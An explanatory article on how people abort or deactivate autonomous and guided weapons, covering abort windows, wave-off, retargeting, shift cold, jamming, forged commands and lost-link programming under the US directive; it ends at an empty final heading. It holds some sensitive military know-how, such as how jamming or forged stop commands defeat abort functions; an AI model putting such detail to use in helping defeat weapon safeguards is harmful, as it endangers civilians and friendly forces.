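# Stopping autonomous weapons: abort, deactivation and the case of automatic defences

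## What is there to stop, and when can a person step in?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mainly to protect ships, bases and vehicles from missiles and rockets that arrive too fast for a crew to handle one at a time. Such a weapon needs only a radar, a gun and a list of preset criteria. Not all of them rely on artificial intelligence, as A News pointed out in a November 2026 report on the United Nations talks about these weapons.

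Such a weapon can fire at the wrong thing, so most defensive systems of this kind give a person some way to intervene. How well this works depends on what the person is trying to stop, which could be a missile already in the air or a defensive system that keeps firing at whatever fits its criteria. A control that stops the missile may not stop the system that launched it from firing again.

### Who picks the target

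Countries have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The terms used in much of the public debate are the US military's, and come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive on how the US armed forces develop and use weapons with autonomous functions.

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon system designed so that operators can step in and end engagements, including when the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Some damage may therefore occur before an operator ends the engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target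 groups, that an operator has selected. Many of its other functions may be automatic, such as tracking and ranking targets, timing the shot and homing in.

Many writers instead describe a human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons, in that order. The match is useful but slightly misleading, because it makes supervised weapons seem only partly autonomous, while the directive classes them as autonomous weapons.

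The categories are based on who picks the target, not on whether anyone can stop the weapon afterwards. Nobody can recall a "fire and forget" missile after launch, but it counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose its target. A ship's gun that picks its own targets counts as autonomous even though its operator can switch it off.

The directive is less clear about how narrowly the operator has to choose. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, tests this distinction with a hypothetical swarm of drones launched at a formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for the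 individual vehicles. If nobody can recall the drones at that point, the last human decision in the attack came before the tanks scattered.

The definitions may change, because a presidential memorandum signed on 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The Pentagon appears not to have reissued the directive by early December 2026.

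### The main kinds of system

Close-in guns on warships are rapid-fire cannon with their own radar, which shoot at missiles in the last seconds before they reach the ship. The American Phalanx dates from 1980. By 2015, 25 navies had it, according to *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The Dutch Goalkeeper does the same job.

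Surface-to-air missile batteries have a much longer range and fire guided missiles at aircraft and other missiles. The best-known American examples are Patriot, on land, and Aegis, the combat system that runs air defence on many warships. Both have modes in which they can engage targets without an operator choosing each one.

Vehicle protection systems do a similar job for a single tank or other armoured vehicle. Sensors pick up an approaching rocket or anti-tank missile and the system destroys it close to the hull. The Soviet Drozd dates from 1983 and the Israeli Trophy from 2007.

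All of these have, or can have, an automatic defence mode, in which the system fires at whatever meets preset criteria unless a person stops it. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with supervised automatic defences in 2015. The count is rough because it includes countries that only had such a system in development, and it is now more than ten years old, so it is a poor guide to the number today.

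Loitering munitions are weapons of attack that an operator launches into an area, where they fly a search pattern until they find a target and dive into it. The Israeli Harpy, which homes in on enemy radars, has been able to search and attack without an operator since the early 1990s. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous munition that can reportedly carry out the whole attack without operator control. Other models are harder to classify. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage or abort, according to Just Security. If so, the drones are capable of autonomy but semi-autonomous in use. The manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 describes its strikes as fully operator-controlled, but some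 analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously in Libya, where it attacked without a data connection to an operator.

Interceptor drones share features with both families. They are small uncrewed aircraft that a defender sends up to ram an attacking drone or explode beside it. An operator may steer one by video all the way to the target, or let the drone's own seeker guide it for the last part of the chase. Their purpose is defensive, but they are flying munitions, so stopping one poses much the same problem as stopping a loitering munition.

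### One engagement, from detection to strike

A missile battery is guarding an air base when its radar detects an object and begins to track it. To identify the object, the system checks stored data against its speed, height, course and replies to an electronic friend-or-foe query. The system selects the object as a target, perhaps ahead of several others, and fires. The interceptor flies out and hits the object or explodes near it. The engagement itself, meaning the use of force against this one target, runs from the decision to fire until impact or termination.

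People can enter the sequence at three points. The first is human activation, when someone switches on the battery, or its automatic mode, for a given place and time. The second is human approval, when a person consents to a particular shot between target selection and firing. The third comes after the decision to fire, when a person can only stop the shot.

| Type of weapon | Human activation | Human approval | Stopping an engagement |
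|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Yes | Yes, through the operator's choice of target or specific group | Only if the munition can receive a command |
| Operator-supervised | Yes | No | Yes by design, if there is time |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | Yes | No | No |

Human approval catches fewer errors than one might expect. Scharre and Horowitz describe a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot cannot see the target, even in an image, and judges from radar data, altitude, airspeed, friend-or-foe signals and a general grasp of the situation. If the identification is wrong, the person who approves the shot may be relying on the same wrong information as the computer, so the error can go unnoticed until the missile is on its way.

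In an automatic defence mode nobody approves the individual shot, so more depends on the decision to activate the mode. The person who switches it on cannot know exactly what it will fire at, or when, but can judge whether friendly aircraft are about, whether an attack is likely, and how long the mode should stay on. American policy gives weight to such judgements. The Congressional Research Service explains that the "human judgment" the Pentagon asks for means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

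### The abort window

The abort window is the time in which a stop command can still prevent the harm. It opens with the decision to fire and closes a little before the strike, because the command takes time to arrive and the weapon takes time to respond. If that delay is *d* and the time from decision to strike is *t*, the window lasts *t* − *d*. Within it a person has to notice that something is wrong, decide to stop the weapon and give the command.

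Flight time therefore sets an upper limit on how long a person has to step in, and it varies enormously. Some cruise missiles fly for several hours. By Scharre and Horowitz's figures, the American HARM, a missile that homes in on radars, covers its maximum range of 90 kilometres in about four and a half minutes. In close-in defence, an anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second (an illustrative speed) crosses the last three kilometres in ten seconds, and the gun has to fire and hit it well within that time.

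A long flight gives people time to intervene only if they can still communicate with the weapon. The Harpy can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours, but Scharre and Horowitz place it among the weapons that nobody can monitor or halt after launch, which would make its abort window zero. Operators can redirect the Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile in flight through a communications link, so they have at least part of its flight time to intervene.

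### A missile in the air, and a mode that is still on

Aborting means ending an engagement after it has begun but before the weapon takes effect. Deactivating means switching off a weapon, or its automatic mode, so that it begins no new engagement. People commonly call both "stopping the weapon", which obscures a practical difficulty.

Suppose the battery at the air base, in automatic mode, has fired two interceptors at an object that an officer then recognises as a friendly aircraft. If the officer switches the mode off, the battery stops firing, but the two interceptors already in the air fly on if they steer themselves. If the officer instead destroys both interceptors in flight but leaves the mode on, the battery can fire at the aircraft again, because it is still on the radar and still meets the criteria. To protect the aircraft, the officer has to destroy the interceptors within the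 abort window and also switch the mode off.

An operator cannot abort rounds once they have left a gun's barrel, because ordinary shells cannot receive a command. The operator can only cut the burst short and prevent the next one.

Scharre and Horowitz, who regard supervised defences as essential to surviving in modern warfare, write that operators may not be able to intervene before an inappropriate engagement occurs, but can then stop the system from functioning further. They add that the operators of these defences sit in the same vehicle or on the same base and can reach the hardware, so a software fault or a cyber attack need not prevent them from shutting the system down. If they are right, a supervisor can limit a run of errors but may well be too late to prevent the first. That may be good enough if the first error wastes a burst over open sea, but not if it hits an airliner.

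A person may also need to stop a system that has not broken down. The Department of Defense counts as a "failure" any inability of the system to perform as intended, and its list of causes includes coding errors, malfunctions, human error, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations on the battlefield. A battery that fires at a friendly aircraft because the aircraft fits its criteria may have no fault that a self-test would find. Someone outside the system has to recognise the mistake, which takes up some of the time available to step in. The directive covers the two kinds of stop in separate provisions, one on ending engagements and the other on procedures for deactivating functions.

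### The dispute about speed

Automatic defence exists because some attacks leave no time for approval. In the situations that Scharre and Horowitz describe, a person could not approve every shot and still defend effectively. The case for automatic defence is stronger in a saturation attack, when more weapons come in than defenders can handle one at a time. Stepping in can also do harm, because an operator who wrongly aborts an interceptor lets a missile through to the people the interceptor was meant to protect.

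But a supervisor would have to catch a mistake in the same few seconds that are too short for a person to give approval. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned in 2013 that the power to override may be limited in practice, because machine processes run in nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no access to the information behind them. In such cases, he argued, people are in fact out of the loop.

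Scharre and Horowitz point out that militaries had used these defences only narrowly up to 2015. The systems guarded bases and vehicles with people in them, fired at objects and not at people, and had operators close by. This is only partly reassuring, because the "objects" include aircraft, which have crews and passengers. Still, a system that shoots only at incoming rockets a few metres from a tank can identify its targets more easily than one that has to tell a bomber from an airliner at long range. US policy also distinguishes between systems, exempting some supervised local defences from a senior-level review.

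The argument from speed now extends beyond close-in defence. In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the new text as envisioning "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances may require completely autonomous systems. Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

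## How can an operator call off a weapon already in flight?

An operator can call off a weapon in flight only if the weapon can still receive a command and has enough time, height and energy to carry it out. Depending on the weapon, the operator may be able to make it climb away and circle, send it to a different target, steer it into empty ground or bring it back. The best-documented examples are semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators choose the target. The same limits would apply to an autonomous weapon with the same airframe and radio.

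### Breaking off a dive

The Switchblade is a family of small American loitering munitions that soldiers launch from a tube and control from a tablet. Its manufacturer, AeroVironment, calls the abort function "wave-off". AeroVironment's *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade® Loitering Munitions* (2025) lists wave-off and "recommit", which lets the operator attack again, among the features that the company's three new models share.

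AeroVironment's patent *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle* describes how an operator can switch a small drone out of an attack. During the dive, the drone homes in on the target by itself while its processor keeps checking for a signal to change mode. If the operator sees a reason to stop on the video, they send that signal. The processor then stops homing and turns the drone up and away from the target. The propeller may have had little or no power during the dive, so the motor speeds up to regain height. The drone then flies to a stored waypoint or goes back to searching, and the operator can attack the same target again or pick another.

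All this takes spare energy and lift. One version in the patent weighs 1 to 1.5 kg and flies for 10 to 30 minutes on a 44 watt-hour battery. AeroVironment states that the munition has enough energy to resume the search even after an almost completed dive. At the last point where an abort is possible, it can manoeuvre at about 2 to 2.5 times the acceleration of gravity.

According to the patent, the munition can no longer escape once it is about two to three seconds from the target or the ground. Manufacturers' publicity tends to leave this out. AeroVironment's announcement in ASDNews, *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020), says operators of the Switchblade 600 can abort "at any time". Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) promised "cessation of attack at any stage" for its Mini Harpy, in a statement carried in Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*.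 The patent is more believable, because a winged munition needs time to turn. However, it describes a design that could take many forms, and its figures are not test results for any particular Switchblade.

IAI's larger Harop also has an abort function. IAI's sales brochure *HAROP* (2025) lists an endurance of nine hours and states that the weapon "may be aborted if required", but does not specify how late it can be aborted. The operator controls it through a two-way data link with a range of about 200 km, according to The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), and can select one of several Harops in the air to search and attack.

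A wave-off leaves an armed munition in the air. A Harop that breaks off early in its flight may have hours left to find another target. The Switchblade 600 can fly for a little over 40 minutes in total, according to AeroVironment's *Switchblade® 600*, so its operator must decide fairly soon where it will come down.

### Giving a missile a new target

The Block IV Tomahawk is linked to its controllers by satellite. *Tomahawk* (2025), a page from the US Navy's air systems command (NAVAIR), explains that controllers can switch the missile to any of 15 stored alternate targets or send it to any other GPS coordinates. The missile can also circle over an area and send back a picture from its camera.

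Raytheon (2015), the Tomahawk's manufacturer, described a test that combined these functions. The destroyer USS Gridley launched one of the missiles, which took a photograph, transmitted it to fleet headquarters and began to circle. Controllers in Bahrain then gave the missile a new aim point on a Navy range. The test showed that people far from the launching ship can redirect a missile in flight, although it was an exercise and not an attack on a defended target.

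The U.S. Navy's *Tomahawk Cruise Missile* (2021) gives a range of 1,600 km, which would take nearly two hours to fly at an assumed 880 km/h. Finding a safe place to send the missile is harder than finding time to redirect it, because it carries a warhead in the 1,000-pound class and cannot land. The 15 stored alternates are also targets, so switching to one would only move the attack. To cancel the attack, controllers would have to enter the coordinates of empty land or sea that the missile still has the fuel to reach.

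### Steering a bomb into empty ground

A laser-guided bomb steers towards a spot of laser light that an aircraft or a soldier on the ground shines on the target. If the operator moves the spot, the bomb follows it. Pilots use this to make a bomb miss, a technique called "shift cold".

An operator can call off some guided weapons in flight by "shifting cold", which means redirecting the munition from its intended point of impact to another location, generally to avoid harming civilians or friendly forces. This definition comes from the military lawyers Mike Schmitt and Matthew King in *The “Shift Cold” Military Tactic*, a legal commentary at Just Security. The US military's dictionary classes the tactic as a "post-launch abort". According to a companion article at Just Security, only certain guided weapons, mainly laser-guided ones, allow it, and the Israeli Air Force also uses it. Armed forces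 typically classify the instructions for it, so outsiders cannot tell how often pilots try it or how often it works.

One British case did become public. StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2009) recounts how the pilot of a Harrier jet was guiding a Paveway IV bomb towards a moving vehicle that carried a Taliban leader when the vehicle stopped near some civilians. The pilot steered the bomb into a nearby field, where it exploded and injured no one, and the vehicle sped away. Several days later another bomb hit the target. StrategyPage is a secondary source, so the details call for some caution, but the story gives a fair idea of what is lost in a successful shift cold, which in this case was a bomb and several days.

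Diverting a bomb also depends on having empty ground nearby. A falling bomb has no engine and cannot climb away, so it must land somewhere inside a cone that narrows as it descends, as AeroVironment points out in its patent. Suppose a bomb can accelerate sideways at 1 g, an invented figure. With ten seconds left it can move its point of impact by about 490 metres, with three seconds left by 44 metres, and with one second left by 5 metres. In a town there may be no empty ground within reach even at ten seconds, and a shift of 44 metres may not move the blast far enough from the people the pilot wants to spare.

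### Destroying the weapon or disarming it

The officer at the air base in the earlier example destroyed two interceptors by remote command. This method, called command destruct, needs a working radio link and an onboard means of breaking up the weapon. The debris keeps moving forward as it falls and may land far from the explosion. This matters little over the sea, but over a city the operator has to weigh the harm from falling debris against the harm the intact weapon would do.

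Disarming a weapon means setting its fuze not to detonate the warhead, but the weapon still comes down. A 15 kg munition (the weight of a Switchblade 600) hitting the ground at 50 metres a second has about as much energy as a one-tonne car moving at 22 km/h. Somebody then has to find and remove the unexploded warhead.

An "abort" button does not necessarily destroy or disarm a weapon. The Navy's Tomahawk page mentions retargeting and circling but no command to destroy or disarm the missile, and IAI's Harop brochure mentions only the ability to abort. Some munitions destroy themselves after a set time or event, but this happens automatically, not at an operator's command.

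### Bringing an interceptor home

Anduril's Roadrunner-M is a jet-powered interceptor that takes off vertically with an explosive warhead and can land again if it has not detonated the warhead. In The War Zone's *Roadrunner Reusable Anti-Air Interceptor Breaks Cover*, Anduril's chief strategy officer, Chris Brose, says that when a sensor detects a possible threat, an operator sends up a Roadrunner to take a closer look. The operator can then order an attack if the object is hostile or recall the aircraft if it is not. Palmer Luckey, the company's founder, claims that the Roadrunner can refuel and take off again within a couple of minutes.

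An operator can launch a Roadrunner before deciding whether to attack, whereas launching an ordinary interceptor is itself the decision to fire. The Roadrunner's engagement begins only when the operator orders the attack, so a recall before then is not strictly an abort. It may well be more useful than an abort, since the operator gains time and information before committing to an attack.

Recall needs a link, a safe landing place and enough fuel to get there. According to Anduril's announcement in ASDNews, *Anduril Unveils Roadrunner & Roadrunner-M* (2023), unused aircraft return to a pre-designated location. They come back with live explosives on board, but the company maintains that crews can safely recover the warhead along with the aircraft, according to Overt Defense's *Anduril Industries Reveals Roadrunner VTOL Drone Family* (2023). The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*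 also lists a return to base after an aborted mission, but notes that no figures for range or loiter time are public. Without them, nobody outside the company and its customers can work out how late in a flight an operator can recall the aircraft.

Brose told reporters that Anduril had already demonstrated recall in testing. The best public description covers a demonstration in Nevada in November 2023. The operator marked a target drone as hostile, launched a Roadrunner-M and ordered it to attack. The aircraft registered the interception with a proximity sensor instead of exploding, so it could fly back and show its vertical landing. This is good evidence that the aircraft can return, but the operator did not cancel the attack partway through.

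| Method | What it needs | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Wave-off | Two-way link, live video, spare power and lift | An armed munition in the air, with less battery or fuel |
| Retargeting | Link, fuel, a safe place to aim at | A missile that still strikes somewhere |
| Shift cold | Control of the guidance, a view of the area, empty ground within reach | An explosion in a different place |
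| Command destruct | Link, a means of breaking up the weapon | Falling debris |
| Disarming | Link, a fuze that accepts the command | A falling weapon, then an unexploded warhead |
| Recall | Link, fuel for the return, a landing site | An armed aircraft on the ground |

### How long does the operator have?

Suppose a loitering munition begins its dive 1,000 metres from the target and flies at a steady 50 metres a second. That speed is realistic, since AeroVironment's *2025 Product Catalog* (2025) lists a sprint speed of 185 km/h, or about 51 metres a second, for a portable anti-armour munition.

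The dive lasts 20 seconds. Allow one second for the stop command to reach the munition and three seconds for the munition to turn away. The abort window is then 20 − 4 = 16 seconds. If the operator needs three seconds to notice the problem and four to decide what to do, the sum is:

20 − 3 (divert) − 1 (transmit) − 4 (decide) − 3 (notice) = 9 seconds

The operator can therefore abort the strike only if the problem becomes visible within the first nine seconds of the dive, while the munition is still at least 550 metres away. If someone walks into view ten seconds before impact, the operator can't abort in time.

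AeroVironment's patent gives a more optimistic estimate, in which the operator adds only 0.5 to 1.5 seconds of delay and a command three seconds before the closest approach may be enough. That seems plausible when the operator is waiting for one particular event, ready to press the button, but it is much less plausible when the operator has to work out whether the figure beside a truck is a soldier or a passer-by.

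The result also depends heavily on speed and angle. At 100 metres a second the same dive takes ten seconds, and an operator with the same reaction times would be one second too late even if the problem was visible from the start. A Switchblade 600 normally flies below 700 feet (about 210 metres), and its top speed is a little over 160 km/h. From 700 feet at that speed, a vertical dive would take under five seconds, while a path 15 degrees below the horizontal would take about 18.

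BAE Systems, which makes guided weapons, argues that the final homing phase lasts only seconds, too short for human decisions and communication. This is right for a five-second dive, but in a 20-second dive an attentive operator could still catch a mistake that was visible early on.

Other weapons give the operator no realistic chance to abort. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, uses the example of the CBU-105 in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security. This dispenser glides over a group of vehicles and releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own target within seconds. Supervising them all would take 40 operators, one per munition. Work concludes that a blanket rule requiring the power to deactivate a weapon at every step would be unrealistic, and might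 push commanders towards unguided weapons that do more damage to bystanders. His example is a strong argument against such a rule, but a weaker one against requiring an abort function on a single munition that circles for 40 minutes with a camera and a radio.

### The chance that a stop succeeds

Having enough time is not sufficient, because several other things have to go right as well. A simple model multiplies their probabilities:

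P(stop) = P(notice) × P(decide in time) × P(link works) × P(mechanism works)

With values of 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.95, the result is about 0.48. These inputs are invented, but they show how four steps that each succeed most of the time can produce an abort function that fails more often than it works. In this example, improving the link would help most. A perfect link would raise the result to 0.68, while a perfect mechanism would raise it only to 0.50. An operator who noticed every problem and always decided in time would raise it to 0.67.

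Multiplying the four figures is correct only if each already takes account of the steps before it. Multiplying separate averages assumes that the steps are independent, and they probably are not. AeroVironment notes in its patent that the view from a high orbit may be too coarse to tell one vehicle from another, and that the picture improves as the munition closes in. Operators are therefore likely to spot some mistakes late, when they have the least time to decide and the munition is low enough that hills and buildings can block the radio signal. If they spot many mistakes only in those last seconds, the true figure is lower than 0.48.

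An operator who notices a problem on live video knows that the link was working a moment ago, so an abort command may be more likely than average to get through.

### When jamming removes the option

A jammer transmits noise on the weapon's frequencies so that the real signal no longer gets through. This can block the video, so the operator does not see a reason to abort, or the command channel, so the operator sees the reason but cannot send the abort command.

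The effect of jamming depends on whether the weapon needs its operator in order to hit. If a person has to steer it all the way, jamming will often make it miss. If it can finish the attack by itself, the defender's jamming may fail to stop it and also prevent the attacker from calling it off.

Designers have good military reasons to build weapons that can complete an attack without the operator. AeroVironment's patent includes the option of programming the munition to keep homing if the signal drops out. The patent also describes an operator starting an attack dive only to get a closer look, planning to break it off. If the link failed during such a dive, a munition programmed to keep homing would carry out a strike that nobody had decided on. Other programming is possible, so what a weapon does after losing contact is itself a design choice.

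The war in Ukraine has produced weapons that can keep operating after they lose contact with their operator. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopter drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, the operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could adjust its course even after losing the pilot's radio signal. Russia's V2U can operate where radio control is impossible. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could also pursue a selected target after losing the data connection, although an operator normally flew them until the final dive.

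These designs suggest that armed forces expect to lose contact near the target. The designs don't show how often this happens, so the 0.7 for the link in the example could be far too high or too low for a real battlefield. They also weaken one of the reasons for maintaining the link, because a force whose drones can hit their targets without a signal gains less from a better radio, unless it values being able to stop them.

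Manufacturers try to protect the link. AeroVironment's catalogue lists frequency hopping, in which the two radios keep changing channels together so that a jammer has to cover many at once. The company's 2025 announcement also includes relays, which let a munition work further from the original operator. Buyers need to check which signal an anti-jamming claim covers. IAI promotes the Harop as immune to jamming of satellite navigation, which helps the munition determine its position, but this is separate from protecting the link that carries an abort command.

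A link also costs money and gives an enemy something to attack. Work describes LOCAAS, an American loitering weapon that could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It tested well, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high. A data link would have let an operator decide whether the weapon should continue, but according to Work, it would also have added cost and "new operational vulnerabilities".

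### Forged commands

One of those vulnerabilities is to forged commands. An enemy that could imitate the operator's stop signal could use any wave-off function to defend itself against the weapon. A forged command to change target could be worse, because the weapon would strike a place the enemy had chosen.

The receiver therefore has to authenticate a command, meaning check who sent it, before obeying. In general terms, the operator's equipment and the weapon share a secret, which the equipment uses to produce a code for each message, and the weapon rejects any message whose code is wrong. The weapon also has to recognise old messages, or an enemy could record a genuine stop command and send it again later. Encryption by itself keeps others from reading a message but does not necessarily prove where it came from. AeroVironment's catalogue lists support for AES-256, a widely used encryption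 standard, but a buyer cannot learn from such an entry how the munition authenticates a stop command.

Strict authentication can also make a weapon reject a genuine order to stop, if the message is damaged or the operator's key doesn't match the weapon's. Designers could in theory check stop commands less strictly than attack commands, so that the weapon errs on the side of stopping. That might be sensible for an attack on a parked vehicle, but it would be dangerous for an interceptor, because an enemy who could trigger false stops would get missiles through to the people behind the defence.

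### Stopping too often or too rarely

Even with a perfect link, an operator has to decide how much doubt is enough to abort an attack. Aborting on less doubt stops more mistaken attacks but also more sound ones.

A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is a mistake, *M* the cost of failing to stop a mistaken attack and *F* the cost of stopping a sound one. Stopping is better on average when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as:

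*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If allowing a mistaken strike is ten times as bad as aborting needlessly, the operator should abort when the chance of a mistake is above 9 per cent. If the two are equally bad, as they might be when an interceptor is the only defence against a missile heading for a crowded barracks, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Nobody can put exact numbers on such harms, and the law may require an operator to cancel an attack regardless of the result. The formula still helps to show how the method of aborting changes the decision.

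If a munition has enough battery left, waving it off delays the attack by perhaps a few minutes, because the operator can try again. Recalling a Roadrunner uses only some fuel, which is why Brose advertises it as a weapon that one can "launch without regret". A shift cold uses up the bomb and may let the target escape, as the Harrier pilot's did. If an operator destroys an interceptor seconds before it would have hit a missile, there is no time for another attempt. The less an operator loses by aborting, the less doubt they need to justify it, so it is much easier to be cautious with a munition that can attack again.

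Letting software abort an attack involves the same trade-off. AeroVironment's patent covers a munition that breaks off automatically when its camera image changes by more than a set amount. This would save the second or so that a person needs to respond and would work without a link to the operator. But a change in the image is only a rough sign that an attack is a mistake. Smoke or a passing shadow might end a justified attack if the threshold were low, while a high threshold might let the munition fly on towards a person who had just stepped into the corner of the frame.

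## What stops a weapon that no operator can reach?

When an operator cannot contact a weapon, only the limits that people built into it or programmed before launch can stop it. These limits work without a radio link, so an enemy cannot disable them by blocking it. But nobody is watching for changes near the target. For example, a timer that ends the search for targets after ten minutes will not prevent an attack if a bus drives up to the target in the ninth minute.

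### Limits on time, area and number of attacks

A time-out ends the weapon's search after a set time, which also limits how far the weapon can go. A munition flying at 100 km/h (an illustrative speed) can get about 67 km from its launch point in 40 minutes, so it could attack anywhere in a circle of roughly 14,000 square kilometres. A ten-minute time-out reduces the distance to 17 km and the area to about 870 square kilometres, one-sixteenth as much. The commander's information about the area also ages by at most ten minutes between launch and attack.

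A weapon with a geographic boundary compares its position with an outline in its memory and blocks any attack outside that outline. If its navigation is wrong by 500 metres, the boundary in effect moves by 500 metres, perhaps far enough to include the edge of a village. Planners can allow for this by drawing the outline further in. A weapon can also have a time-out, which is harder to disrupt than a boundary because a clock needs no outside signal.

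A cap on engagements limits how many times a weapon may attack before a person has to authorise more. A loitering munition with one warhead already has a cap of one. A cap matters more for a gun or missile battery, which could otherwise repeat the same mistake until it ran out of ammunition. Caps on individual weapons do little to limit a swarm, because 50 munitions with a cap of one can still make 50 attacks.

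A self-destruct mechanism destroys a munition after a set time or event. A self-deactivating munition automatically loses something it needs to function, such as battery power. Self-destruct leaves less explosive behind, but the explosion may injure anyone nearby. Self-deactivation can be very reliable, since a battery runs down even if everything else has failed, but it leaves all the explosive behind. Every loitering munition also has a crude time limit, because its fuel or battery runs out.

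The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must terminate the engagement or get further input from the operator. If the link to the operator is down, the weapon must terminate the engagement.

The 2012 version of the directive limited time but not area. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted that version, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the new limit on area means the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons and considers the directive inadequate overall, called the new limit a positive development.

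But the directive sets no maximum, so a nine-hour search over hundreds of kilometres could comply if the commander intended it. Human Rights Watch points out that the wording on testing also became weaker. In 2012 tests and training were supposed to "ensure" that weapons met the requirements, but since 2023 they have only had to provide "sufficient confidence". The newer wording is arguably more honest, because no test programme can rule out every failure, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is enough.

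### What the weapon does when the link fails

Lost-link behaviour is what designers program a weapon to do when it loses contact with its operator. They have several options, all with drawbacks.

| Response | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Fuel, navigation, a landing site | An armed aircraft comes back to friendly troops, who may not know its condition |
| Loiter | Fuel | The link never recovers and the weapon still has to come down somewhere |
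| Land | Suitable ground, an airframe that can land | An enemy or a civilian finds a live weapon |
| Dive into a safe area | Navigation, an area that is still empty | People have moved into the area since someone chose it |
| Continue | The ability to find or follow the target without help | Nobody can correct a mistake |

Designers can combine responses to a lost link. A munition might loiter for three minutes in case the signal returns, then dive into an empty field. Designers also have to decide how long the signal must be gone before the link counts as lost. With a limit of one second, a hill between the operator and the munition could end the mission, while with a limit of ten minutes, the munition may spend that long searching without supervision.

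A rough calculation shows why a military force is tempted to let its weapons continue after they lose contact. Suppose it launches 100 munitions and loses contact with 30, the same invented rate as in the earlier example. If the 30 return, at most 70 attack. If they continue and 80 per cent of them still reach a target, the total rises to 94. Now suppose the enemy improves its jamming and cuts off 90. Only ten munitions attack if the 90 return, compared with 82 if they continue. Programming weapons to return when they lose contact therefore lets the enemy send them home by jamming them.

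According to Just Security, the V2U, a Russian loitering munition described by Ukrainian intelligence, can reportedly use AI to find and select its own targets. If so, losing the link to its operator would not affect the attack. This account comes from Russia's opponent in the war and should be treated with caution. It also does not establish how often the V2U chooses its own targets, or whether the Russians limit its flights by time or area.

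American writers make the same military argument. The Congressional Research Service (2024) says some believe fully autonomous weapons would allow operations where communications are poor or absent and traditional systems may not work. An article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks argued that autonomous weapons are "increasingly critical" as the US military prepares for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. Hall (2017), an analyst for the US Joint Staff, also predicted in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that degraded communications would drive the need for more autonomy. He added that such systems need fail-safes, partly because an enemy might take one over by cyber attack. However, the most obvious fail-safe for a lost link is to break off the attack, which conflicts with the aim of operating without communications.

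### The American rule on lost communications

In 2012 the Department of Defense adopted a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as missiles on a drone. Designers had to make sure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

Suppose a drone carries two missiles, its operator selects a truck, and the link fails. Under this rule, the drone could still fire at the truck but could not look for another target. The rule therefore allowed a limited form of "continue". The Switchblade 600's reported ability to pursue a selected target after losing its data connection is consistent with the rule. The rule prevented the weapon from choosing a wrong new target, but it did not protect civilians who approached the truck after the link had failed.

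The rule did not cover weapons that the Pentagon classed as autonomous, because those select their own targets by definition. Three senior officials had to approve these weapons before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applied, such as the one for supervised local defence.

The Department of Defense left this sentence out when it replaced the directive in January 2023. Two other provisions now have most of the same effect. The first defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. The second exempts such a weapon from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to function as an autonomous weapon. A drone programmed to hunt for new targets after losing its link has such a mode, so it needs the review unless another exemption covers it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review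 in cases of urgent military need.

The old rule governed how the weapon behaves when communications fail, whereas the new provisions depend on what its makers intend. The new provisions therefore do not make the old rule redundant, though perhaps the drafters thought they did. If a drone that had lost communications selected a new target because of an unforeseen flaw, its design would have broken the 2012 rule, but the drone could still count as semi-autonomous under the 2023 definition. The general requirements on testing and robustness would still apply to it, though they do not mention this particular failure.

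### Mines, torpedoes and the arithmetic of backups

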